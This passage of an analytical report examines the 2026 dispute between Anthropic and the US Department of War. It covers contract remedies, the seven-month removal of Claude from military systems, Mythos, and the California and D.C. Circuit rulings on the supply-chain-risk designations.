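Anthropic cannot see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, so it would probably learn of a policy breach from other people. An integrator's employee might mention it, an official might leak it, or an inspector general might investigate. Anthropic could also ask, as it reportedly asked Palantir about the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro.

Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the "propriety" of using the company's technology in an operation. In his memorandum of 2 March, he treated this as a sign of hostility. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had raised the question "during a time of active military operations" and that the company's terms "clearly permitted" the use.

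Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no objection to the use. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei said the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the job, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not name the executive, and the court had only his description of the remark. Both accounts could be true if the executive was uneasy and the company later decided it had no complaint. Michael's claim that someone asked a question is therefore much better supported than his suggestion that Anthropic might interfere with an operation.

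The operation tested whether Anthropic could check for a breach of its usage policy, but if Michael was right that the terms permitted the use, it did not test what Anthropic would do about one. A company that can't see how its customer uses a model has to ask someone, and Anthropic's question counted against it. Other suppliers may conclude that they should not ask. A contract could solve the problem by giving the developer a regular report from a cleared official, so that compliance questions would be routine and not first raised in the middle of a war.

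The Department also had reason to worry about any sign of disapproval from Anthropic. Ma reports that Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable the company had become and that they risked losing access.

### What could a supplier do about a breach?

US procurement law gives suppliers less freedom to end a contract than OpenAI suggests. The company says that if the government broke its terms, "as with any contract, we could terminate it". Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard terms for commercial purchases, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, but the contractor must normally keep working during a dispute. The GSA's standard clause on commercial software terms has long explicitly required a supplier that thinks an agency has breached its licence to keep performing while it pursues a legal claim.

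A serious enough breach by the government can release a contractor from its duties. But a contractor that stops work on that basis takes a large risk, because it will be in breach itself if a judge later disagrees.

Suppliers usually bring contract claims against the US government under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The supplier first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. If the officer rejects it, the supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. These bodies can award money, but in an ordinary contract dispute they generally can't order an agency to stop what it is doing.

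Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. If an agency used Claude for a forbidden search and paid the normal price, Anthropic would struggle to show a loss that a court could measure. The people harmed would be the Americans whose data was searched, and they have no rights under the contract.

The Department's direct agreements may give developers more power to enforce their usage terms. "Other transaction" agreements, such as Anthropic's 2025 award, usually fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so the parties can largely write their own rules for disputes. A developer could negotiate a right to suspend service after a breach. OpenAI may have such a right, although the clauses it has published don't include one.

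A developer that supplies the government only through an integrator is in a weaker position because it usually cannot sue the agency for breach of contract. It can sue the integrator, but it relies on that company for access to the government. It can also ask the integrator to bring a claim against the government on its behalf.

A developer that has no direct contract with the government can also sue it for copyright infringement, as *Bitmanagement Software v. United States* shows. The US Navy bought a small company's graphics software through a reseller and installed it on hundreds of thousands of computers. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright by failing to meet a condition of its permission to copy the software. The company had sought tens of millions of dollars, but the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400. Federal law allows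 only a claim for money when the government infringes a copyright, so the company could not have obtained an order to stop the copying. An AI developer would also face the difficulty of showing that a forbidden use of its model infringed copyright.

Secrecy might defeat even a strong claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over the Navy's cancellation of a stealth aircraft programme, the Supreme Court held that if state secrets prevent judges from deciding a contract dispute, they may have to leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. A developer that accused an intelligence agency of misusing its model would probably need classified records to prove it, and could lose because only the government had those records.

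These remedies are slow and uncertain for a developer that wants to stop a forbidden use. Once its existing obligations end, the developer can decline to renew the contract or supply the next model without a judge's permission. The effect depends on how quickly the customer can replace the model.

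## How hard is it for a government to change supplier?

The Department of War took a little over seven months to stop using Claude. President Trump and Secretary Hegseth ordered the change on 27 February 2026. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement from a spokesperson. The changeover is the best evidence so far of the money, time and lost capability involved in replacing one supplier's frontier model with another's.

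The Department had no ready substitute for Claude, which was then the only AI model on its classified systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. xAI had just signed an agreement to put Grok on those systems, but sources told the news site Axios that Grok might not fully replace Claude.

### What has to be redone

Replacing the model file is quick. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Most of the work is in replacing what people have built around the old model and what they have learned about it.

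Accreditation is probably the slowest part. A new model has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. Estimates for replacing Claude varied widely. One contractor expected recertification to take months, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a March Reuters report carried by Military Times. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

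Engineers also have to rework the connections between the model and other software. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Ordinary code that Claude helped to write will still run without Claude, but prompts often depend on how a particular model responds. Suppose a workflow asks Claude for the place names in a report and passes the list to a mapping program. If the new model adds a polite sentence before the list, the mapping program may fail until an engineer changes the prompt or the code that reads the answer.

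Staff had also built agents, which give a model instructions and tools so that it can work through a task by itself. Developers told Reuters they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

| Part of the system | What people have to redo | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Security review of the new model and its connections | The host's computers and the platform's own approval, if the new model runs there |
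| Connections to other software | Adapt and retest each link | Databases and most ordinary code |
| Prompts and harness | Adjust prompts and rebuild agents | Search tools, stored documents and the design of each workflow |
| Evaluations | Run every test again and set new baselines | The test questions and the human answers |
| User training | Learn where the new model goes wrong | General skill in asking questions and checking answers |
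| Contractors' products | Find every use of the old model, replace it and certify the result | Products that never depended on it |

The last column rests mostly on how such systems work in general, since the reports about Claude concentrate on what people lost.

Users' habits from the old model can cause trouble even after the new one works. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look. Kahn, who studies how people come to rely too much on machines, worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users will have to adjust the most because they built the most elaborate workflows.

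Contractors must also find out where they use the model. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a firm may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that even taking an accurate inventory can be complicated. Some smaller firms moved quickly anyway. Capital Brief quotes Harstrick, an investor in defence start-ups, as saying that his companies were replacing Claude within days of the ban because they depended on large defence contracts and read the rules strictly.

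### The removal order and its deadlines

Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended on 27 August. In early March the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which moved the deadline to 2 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that her order also covered contractors' work for the Department. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memorandum that restarted the 180 days, making 29 September the final deadline. Breaking Defense obtained the second memorandum and noted that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

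Passing the order down took up much of that time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, seven weeks into the new 180 days. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a notice asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Contractors who first heard of the order from that notice had 54 days to remove the products, although the laboratory had evidently told some firms earlier.

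Davies let units ask to keep Claude beyond the deadline for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). They had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who advises government contractors, expected "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because firms would struggle to certify that none of their software contained open-source code from Anthropic. It is unclear how many exemptions Davies granted, if any.

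Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude reversibly. The lawsuits gave them a reason to hesitate, since a judge might have ordered the Department to undo the ban.

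The seven months therefore included delays from paperwork and reluctance as well as technical work, and the Department could probably have finished sooner if it had been in a real hurry. But it could also keep running the old model while it prepared the new ones, which a customer in another dispute might not be able to do. Anthropic could not switch off the copies it had delivered, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Trump had also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A supplier that hosted its own model and cut off access overnight would cause much more disruption.

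Civilian agencies removed Claude far faster. By the end of the first week, the Treasury had made Anthropic's models unavailable to its staff, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security had called for firewall blocks. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) disabled Claude but kept users' histories, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

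HHS had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. People who use a chatbot in a separate window can switch more easily than analysts whose main data platform runs on a particular model. Still, these agencies had shown only that they could block a model quickly, not that they could replace it. On 2 March, after announcing that it was disabling Claude, HHS was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

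### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth ordered Claude's removal, and the US military used Claude in the campaign. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude mainly summarised intelligence reports and pointed out patterns in them, faster than a human analyst could. MyJoyOnline reports that, in Maven, officials fed satellite and drone data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Staff also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

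Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. He was describing AI across the whole campaign, so the figure doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an independent agent, and that it had no connection to weapons.

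Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, expected to need over a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations. One expert told Reuters that the continued use was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude. The continued use strongly suggests that the Department had nothing ready to replace Claude that month. It is weaker evidence that Claude was better than its rivals, because few commanders would change a working intelligence system in the first weeks of a war, even for a slightly better one.

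The war also shows that Anthropic could make only limited use of this dependence. The Department needed Claude most in March, when Anthropic was already suing it, but the copies on the Department's systems kept working. Anthropic could have withheld engineering help or newer versions, which might have mattered over several months, but there is no sign that it did.

### What had gone by the autumn

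Under Secretary Michael gave the first detailed progress report on 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that "about 90%" had moved, that the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If he was right about Maven, Palantir finished the hardest known part of the move well within Saunders's 12 to 18 months.

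Several people familiar with the matter described much wider use to the BBC than Michael did. They said the Department was still using Claude in the week before 5 October for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also said Claude had been part of Maven, but the BBC's report doesn't make clear whether it still was in late September. The two accounts are compatible if the last 10 per cent included important intelligence work outside Maven. Otherwise Michael's account was too optimistic, and he had an obvious interest in showing that the Department could manage without Anthropic.

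The BBC could not explain why the removal ran past the original August deadline. Davies's April memorandum accounts for most of the delay, and the Department finished within about a week of her 29 September deadline.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither report is a controlled comparison, and both could be accurate because the suppliers had released new models in between.

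The clearest loss of capability came during the changeover. One official told Reuters that in some cases staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel. Another told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home did as much as four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their inbox. A better model on the same site might therefore not have helped much.

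On 20 November Michael was less categorical about the Department's use of Claude than the October statement had been. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He may have been speaking loosely, but his answer leaves room for some other use. The exclusion remained in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note from November, warned that contractors who relied on Anthropic's models still risked breaching their government contracts.

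### From one supplier to several

Michael now regards the Department's dependence on a single model as a mistake, regardless of the dispute. He told reporters that any one supplier might fall behind, and that the leader changed every month or even every week. Epoch AI's count of a new leader about every seven weeks supports his point. Removing Claude took 31 weeks, long enough at that rate for the lead to change about four times. A customer that starts looking for a replacement only when its supplier falls behind or refuses its terms will usually finish switching too late to benefit from the replacement it chose.

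The Department responded by signing up several suppliers for classified work. xAI reached an agreement first, shortly before the ban, and OpenAI announced its own on 28 February. By June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September ChatGPT and Grok were running in Maven. Sources told the BBC that some military departments had expanded their use of OpenAI's tools.

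After a government signs an agreement with a second supplier, the new model still has to pass a security review, run on the right network and work with the prompts and software that analysts already use. This can take months even on an unclassified system. ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil about half a year after the first reports of its deployment. Maven is better protected against losing a supplier, because its analysts can apparently send the same kind of work to either of two models.

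Hegseth's January strategy called for replaceable parts and set a 30-day target for new models, which was a much faster pace. If the Department could approve a new model in that time, the slowest step in changing supplier would almost disappear. The experience with Claude suggests that the Department was far from able to do so in 2026.

Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because no supplier can withdraw them. But they lag behind the frontier, and switching to one requires the same reviews, prompt changes and retraining as switching to any other model. They are therefore most useful as a reserve that the Department installs and tests before it needs them. It is unclear how far the Department has done this on its classified networks.

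### A design for replaceable models

Wei and Shu, whose paper on military AI takes the state's side, propose building the whole system so that no single model matters very much. Wei and Shu divide the work into six layers, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a batch of reports arrives from drones over a border:

1. The input layer labels each report with its source and how reliable that source is.
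2. One or more commercial models summarise the reports and flag anything unusual.
3. Software that the state owns chooses which model gets which task, converts the answers into a common format and turns to a backup if a model is unavailable.
4. A set of rules, also under state control, decides which answers need human review.
5. An officer with the proper authority decides whether to act.
6. A log records the model, its version, the prompt and what people did with the answer.

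The state also decides when to change versions. It can keep one version for as long as it likes (engineers call this pinning) or return to an earlier one if an update causes trouble. The designers also have to plan a "degraded mode" for when no approved model is available. In the drone example, the software might sort reports by keyword and send them all to human analysts. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

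Their argument is sensible, but they call it "conceptual rather than experimental". They did not build the system or measure how long a swap would take. A test would disconnect the main model during an exercise, time the recovery and compare the quality of the analysts' work before and after.

The design would have made Claude easier to remove. A common format would have spared Palantir some of its rework, and a second approved model would have helped even more. But the design would do little about users' habits, and each new model would still need a security review.

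Who owns the third layer also matters. In Maven, Palantir supplies the software that connects the models to the data. The easier it becomes to replace the model inside Maven, the more the Department may depend on Palantir, whose Maven-related contracts with national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. Wei and Shu avoid this dependence by giving the layer to the state, which would then have to build and maintain it.

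### Mythos

While the Department was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking access to a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April, five days after Davies's second memorandum, Anthropic announced Mythos as a model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

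| Who | When | Known terms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed government partners | After the April announcement | Anthropic helped secure critical software at no cost to national security customers | Anthropic's declaration, which the government did not rebut |
| The National Security Agency and NASA | From about mid-April | Unknown | News reports in the court record |
| Other agencies | Preparing from about mid-April | The White House budget office was drafting protocols for use | News reports in the court record |
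| Pentagon employees | "Throughout" the dispute | Unknown | One of the BBC's sources |

The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, so if the reports are right, one agency in the Department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the Department was under orders to remove Anthropic's models. An exemption might explain this. Michael gave a different reason in May, when he told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government because of its particular ability to find and patch software flaws.

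Mythos helped Anthropic regain access to officials, but the Department hardly changed its position and the company did not get its terms accepted. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that was "not entirely aligned" on the company in September. In the last week of that month, Trump met Amodei twice and then praised him in public, yet the Department stopped using Claude days later. Foretek reported that in November the government was still asking the appeals court not to reconsider the exclusion.

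The agencies that wanted Mythos did not have to concede either, because they could use it to find and repair software flaws without breaking the two restrictions that had caused the dispute, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic kept both restrictions. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) reports that they appear in the company's prospectus for its November share sale, alongside a statement that it works with the federal government, state governments and US allies in areas including cybersecurity and intelligence collection.

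Anthropic also seems to have offered Mythos without asking the Department to change its terms. It might have gained more from its lead if it had made access conditional on a settlement, though that would have supported the Department's claim that Anthropic was trying to dictate to it. Anthropic had little time to make such a bargain. Claude stayed in the Department's systems for seven months partly because so much other software depended on it, but Mythos was new, and little besides its capability kept customers from leaving. By the autumn OpenAI, which already had a contract with the Department, had a model that could break into the UK AI Security Institute's best-defended simulated network.

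## What can a government do to a developer that refuses?

Replacing Claude was the mildest part of the US government's response to Anthropic's refusal. Officials first threatened to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Within a week of the February deadline, they had also declared it a security risk, told military contractors to stop dealing with it and ordered every federal agency to drop its products. Two federal courts have since reviewed different parts of this response and disagree about much of it.

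The table lists the measures from mildest to most severe. If a government buys elsewhere, the developer loses a customer. If it compels supply, the developer can no longer choose whether to sell.

| Measure | What the law requires | February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from another supplier | Ordinary purchasing rules and the terms of existing contracts | Used |
| Exclude a product from national security systems | A written finding of supply chain risk under one of two statutes | Used on 3 March, under both statutes |
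| Bar contractors from using it | The same finding, for their government work; no statute covers their other business | Hegseth ordered both |
| Order every agency to stop | No specific statute; the Constitution forbids retaliation for speech | Trump ordered it on 27 February |
| Compel supply | A finding that the order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | Hegseth threatened it on 24 February but did not use it |

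### Changing supplier

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, can generally decide whom it deals with and on what terms. The government can let a contract lapse or end it early for its own convenience. The main constitutional limit comes from *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking about public matters.

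Nobody in the Anthropic litigation disputed that the Department of War could stop buying Claude. But Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the Department invoked a rarely used security statute instead of using the ordinary procurement channels.

The ordinary rules also allow debarment, a harsher measure that makes a company ineligible for federal contracts for a time, usually because of fraud or serious failures on earlier work. Officials must first give the company notice and a chance to respond. Contractors generally may not award a debarred firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000 unless it is for an off-the-shelf product. The government argued that it could not use its normal purchasing powers to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited this rule as a sign that it could.

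### The two directives of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." He added that the government would not do business with the company again.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to write advertisements for civilian jets. Amazon, which hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Department, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Department.

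Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban on all dealings, and argued that the district court should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant it. The court rejected that argument because the Department chooses its contractors and could enforce the ban by quietly not hiring those who ignored it. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

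Anthropic argued before the D.C. Circuit that the Department was contradicting itself by requiring the company's services during the six-month phase-out while forbidding other contractors to use them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Department needed time to replace Claude, but that doesn't explain why contractors had to immediately stop using it for unrelated work.

Trump's order raised the separate question of whether a president can make every agency drop a supplier. Anthropic argued that he had no such power, but it cited procurement statutes only in passing, and the court held that it had not shown that the order exceeded any constitutional authority he might have. Anthropic still succeeded against the order because the court found that it was retaliatory. A president with a lawful reason might therefore be able to issue a similar one.

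### The threat to compel supply

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, to obtain Claude without its restrictions. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract and put it ahead of other work if he considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and finds the company capable of performing it. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

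A judge would be unlikely to question a finding that the military needed Claude. It is less clear what the government could have ordered Anthropic to do. Officials mostly use this power to make companies fill military orders first for products they already sell, such as engines or steel. Under the regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its terms of sale, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude.

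The government could have answered that Claude Gov already existed and that deleting two clauses from a contract did not require a new product. This argument is fairly strong for models Anthropic had already trained. It is weaker for future models, because Anthropic's researchers would have to train them and because an order about what a model should write when asked would raise free-speech questions that courts have not settled.

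Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, treated the threat to compel supply as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, since a department that thought a company might poison its software would be unlikely to force it to deliver more. Her inference is sound, but officials could have valued Claude and worried instead that its restrictions made it unreliable. In that case, they might well have threatened both to compel supply and to exclude the product.

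### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations against Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it was concerned that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

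| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Military department heads | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
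| What it covers | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | The court set the designation aside | The court upheld the exclusion |

Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official can also require contractors to leave the supplier out of covered government work, but neither statute gives the official power over contractors' private business.

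The difference in wording matters most when a supplier is open about the limits it puts on its product. Suppose a developer announces that it has trained its model to refuse to plan attacks without human approval. Under Section 3252, the government would have to show that the developer was an adversary who might secretly or maliciously undermine a military system. Under Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, the developer is a "person", the training manipulates the product's design and the refusal denies the user a function, whatever the developer's motives.

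### The California judgment of 27 August

Lin first dealt with Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for speaking. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

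She based her finding of motive on the officials' statements. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum supporting the Section 3252 designation, Under Secretary Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The directives also came one day after Amodei published his refusal.

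The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have assessed the same risk if the company had kept quiet. Lin was unconvinced, because the Department had worked under the restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes the resulting designation as unprecedented.

The evidence on motive is more mixed than her ruling suggests. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies if it refused the term. Trump also complained about the contract, accusing the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service. But Hegseth made his threat after weeks of press coverage of the dispute, and a contract disagreement does not explain why Anthropic had to lose customers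 with no connection to the military. Retaliation explains the broadest measures better than it explains the Department's own decision to stop using Claude.

On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a danger and taking away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the Section 3252 designation only after it sued. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Department had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company", and the court held that the Department should first have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let the company respond in writing. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping these steps for Anthropic.

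She then found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition, because the statute concerns "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Department had also broken its own procedures:

- Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and didn't discuss any either.
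- The regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.
- Michael finished his memorandum on the first working day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

The Department had a 26 February report on Anthropic from an outside vendor, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the government later claimed. She concluded that the official explanation was a pretext.

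Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, and permanently enjoined the unlawful measures. She also found that the Department and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted unlawfully by ordering an end to their use of Anthropic's products. Five other agencies, including NASA, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. The ruling does not oblige the government to buy Claude, and any agency may still end a contract for a lawful reason.

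Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, agrees with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This concern about reliability is reasonable, but Section 3252 requires more than an unreliable supplier.

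### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The second case began in an appeals court because the 2018 Act lets a company excluded under Section 4713 petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war. They identified Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of their order.

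Two of the three judges already seemed sympathetic to the government at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Katsas wrote the September opinion and Rao joined it.

The majority began with the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the statute's references to sabotage and malicious conduct showed that Congress meant hostile acts. According to National Law Review, the majority replied that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent and that the statute is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" because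 Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He also wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

The judges also found "ample support" for Hegseth's view that keeping Claude in the Department's systems was a security risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that they cited Claude's past refusals of government requests and the dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. Anthropic had built Claude Gov to reduce such refusals, but the Department could still reasonably fear one at a bad moment, and Hegseth did not have to wait for one before acting.

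On free speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Department considered essential, not to punish the company for supporting AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest, which under the 2018 Act lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier. Anthropic later received a decision on reconsideration, and the court combined a second petition with the first in June.

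The majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Judges usually defer to the executive on military risk, and these judges were reviewing a decision made during the Iran war.

The majority's reading gives officials a great deal of power over AI suppliers. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI says it also runs classifiers around the model it supplies to the Department. Under that reading, every frontier developer manipulates its product. An official would still have to find a significant risk and show that exclusion was necessary, but courts review such findings leniently. A supplier's risk of exclusion would then depend less on how its model works than on whether officials object to it.

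### Judge Henderson's dissent

Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented from the majority's reading of what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an Argentine site's repost of a US news story, quotes her dissent as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". PJ Media likewise reports that she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far. The Clearinghouse's case summary says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, but this is evidently a mistake, since that was the majority's position.

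A common rule for reading statutes supports her. When a general word ends a list of specific ones, judges often give it a meaning similar to theirs. If a law punished anyone who might "forge, steal or otherwise alter" a document, few people would apply it to writers who openly revised their own books. Likewise, "otherwise manipulate" suggests tampering because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function".

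Henderson's reading seems to fit the statute better, though the text is ambiguous enough for judges to disagree in good faith. The majority can point out that "extract data", also in the list, need not be malicious, and that Congress used "adversary" in Section 3252 but chose "any person" for the later law. But that change widened the range of people who could create a risk without necessarily widening what counted as a risk. For example, a criminal or a disgruntled employee might sabotage a product without being a foreign adversary.

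### How can both rulings stand?

Judge Lin reviewed Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under Section 4713. The appeals judges said their ruling was compatible with hers on the statutes, because only Section 3252 requires the risk to come from an adversary.

The two courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had not given it proper notice, while the appeals judges found an ordinary contract disagreement and sufficient notice. The difference in scope explains part of this conflict. The government could have had a legitimate reason to remove Claude from military systems and still have acted unlawfully when it tried to cut Anthropic off from every agency and every military contractor. But Hegseth signed both determinations on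 the same day, after the same negotiations, so the courts were partly judging the same motives.

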